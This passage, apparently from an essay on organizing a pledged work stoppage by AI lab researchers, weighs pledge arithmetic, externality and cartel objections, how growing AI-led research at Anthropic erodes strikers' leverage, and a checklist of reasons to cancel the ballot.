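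Each departure sets the pledge back. If 30 committed people leave who would each have had a 90% chance of stopping work, the organizers lose 27 expected participants and, at 0.4 participants per card, need 68 new signatures to replace them. But departures can also bring in new supporters. In *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, a commenter credits Coxon's resignation with drawing out information from other employees. The organizers can't know in advance which effect will be larger, but setting a ballot date gives people who are thinking of leaving a reason to wait a few months.

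Staying also has a drawback. The same commenter guesses that a lab would usually sideline a researcher who refused capability work, because firing her could make her a martyr. If she later votes yes, she still counts toward the 400, but the lab will already have learned to work without her.

In the discussion of the resignation agreement, one participant argued that suppliers shouldn't collude to fix prices, whether they sell goods or their own labor, and leaned toward banning unions for that reason. They made an exception for externalities, which are harms that fall on people outside a transaction, such as when one boat's catch leaves fewer fish for everyone. A pledge to slow down a dangerous technology seems to fit that exception, since the signers give up pay to protect other people.

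But economists usually want governments to deal with externalities, through taxes or rules, and nobody elected the 200 researchers. One reply is that governments aren't the only option, since the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), described communities that managed shared resources under their own rules. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and then rotated through them. The fishers mostly bore the consequences of their own rules, though, while a delay in AI would affect millions of people who had no vote on it, including patients waiting for new medicines.

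The objection is weaker against a four-week stoppage over evaluators than against an open-ended halt. It is strongest against a strike to protect researchers' own jobs, which would look much more like an ordinary cartel. But job protection is also the demand that American labor law protects best.

### As AI does more of the research

All the figures so far assume that the lab needs its staff. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share in February was under 1%. According to Mint, "leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at that level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no area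 where Claude worked fully autonomously.

How much this weakens a stoppage depends on what happens to AI-led work when its supervisors leave. On a pessimistic assumption, the remaining staff can supervise all of it without spending extra time, but can't take on any of the strikers' other work. If 200 of 800 people stop, the lab then loses a quarter of the 74% of its research that isn't AI-led, which is 18.5% of the total instead of 25%. To cause a 25% loss, the organizers would need about 270 participants, which means 676 cards at the rates of 0.8 and 0.5.

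If AI led 37.5% of the work, the organizers would need cards from all 800. The share of work led by AI at Anthropic grew by about four points a month between February and August, and at that pace it would have passed 37.5% in about November 2026. On this assumption, the pledge may already be unable to work at a lab like Anthropic, even if every employee signed.

The opposite assumption is that every AI-led task still needs the attention of someone who understands it. If a quarter of the staff left, about a quarter of the work would still stop, and each person's absence would idle more machines than it would have a year earlier. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone. On this assumption, staff keep their leverage until the AI no longer needs supervision, and then lose it very quickly.

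The truth probably lies between the two, but the 26% figure can't show where because it doesn't measure how many hours people spend supervising. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes some measures that would help, including the share of a lab's research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of people. An organizer should worry if that share rises while researchers spend less time on each AI-led task.

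Some work will continue during a stoppage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024, AI systems could reproduce published results about 20% of the time in one test, and that they had saturated the test 15 months later. During the four weeks, a lab could have agents repeat and extend experiments its staff had already designed. A commenter on the May pledge raised the worse possibility that progress depends mostly on computing power and data, so losing researchers would matter little. The pledge's author replied that most people still think the labs need researchers, but agreed that the chance to have a major effect may be closing.

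### Reasons to call it off

The committee has 14 days between the result and the start date. It should cancel if it sees any of these signs and can't fix the problem in time:

- The yes votes came mainly from one or two departments, or the law firm reports that a key team fell short.
- Organizers called 40 yes voters chosen at random and fewer than 30 firmly confirmed that they would stop. The plan needs only half to act, but people promise more on the phone than they do on the day.
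- A colleague whom others follow has asked to be let out.
- The company has written to people about their equity or visas, and the lawyers haven't yet answered everyone who is worried.
- The fund has less than $4.9 million, or some of the donors' promises aren't in writing.
- Managers seem to know who voted yes.
- The lab has hired more than 80 people to do the same work since the organizers fixed the list, so 400 votes no longer represent even 46% of the people who could keep the work going.
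- The lab has no important training run or release planned for the four weeks, or has already moved the work to another office.
- More than a quarter of yes voters would accept the company's latest offer.
- The main argument for going ahead is that there may not be another chance. If only 90 people stopped work, they would use up that chance and show the company how few of their colleagues had meant it.

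If the committee cancels, the law firm should destroy the record of who voted yes without showing it to anyone. The cards would remain valid until their expiry date, so the organizers could fix whatever had gone wrong and hold another ballot within a few weeks.
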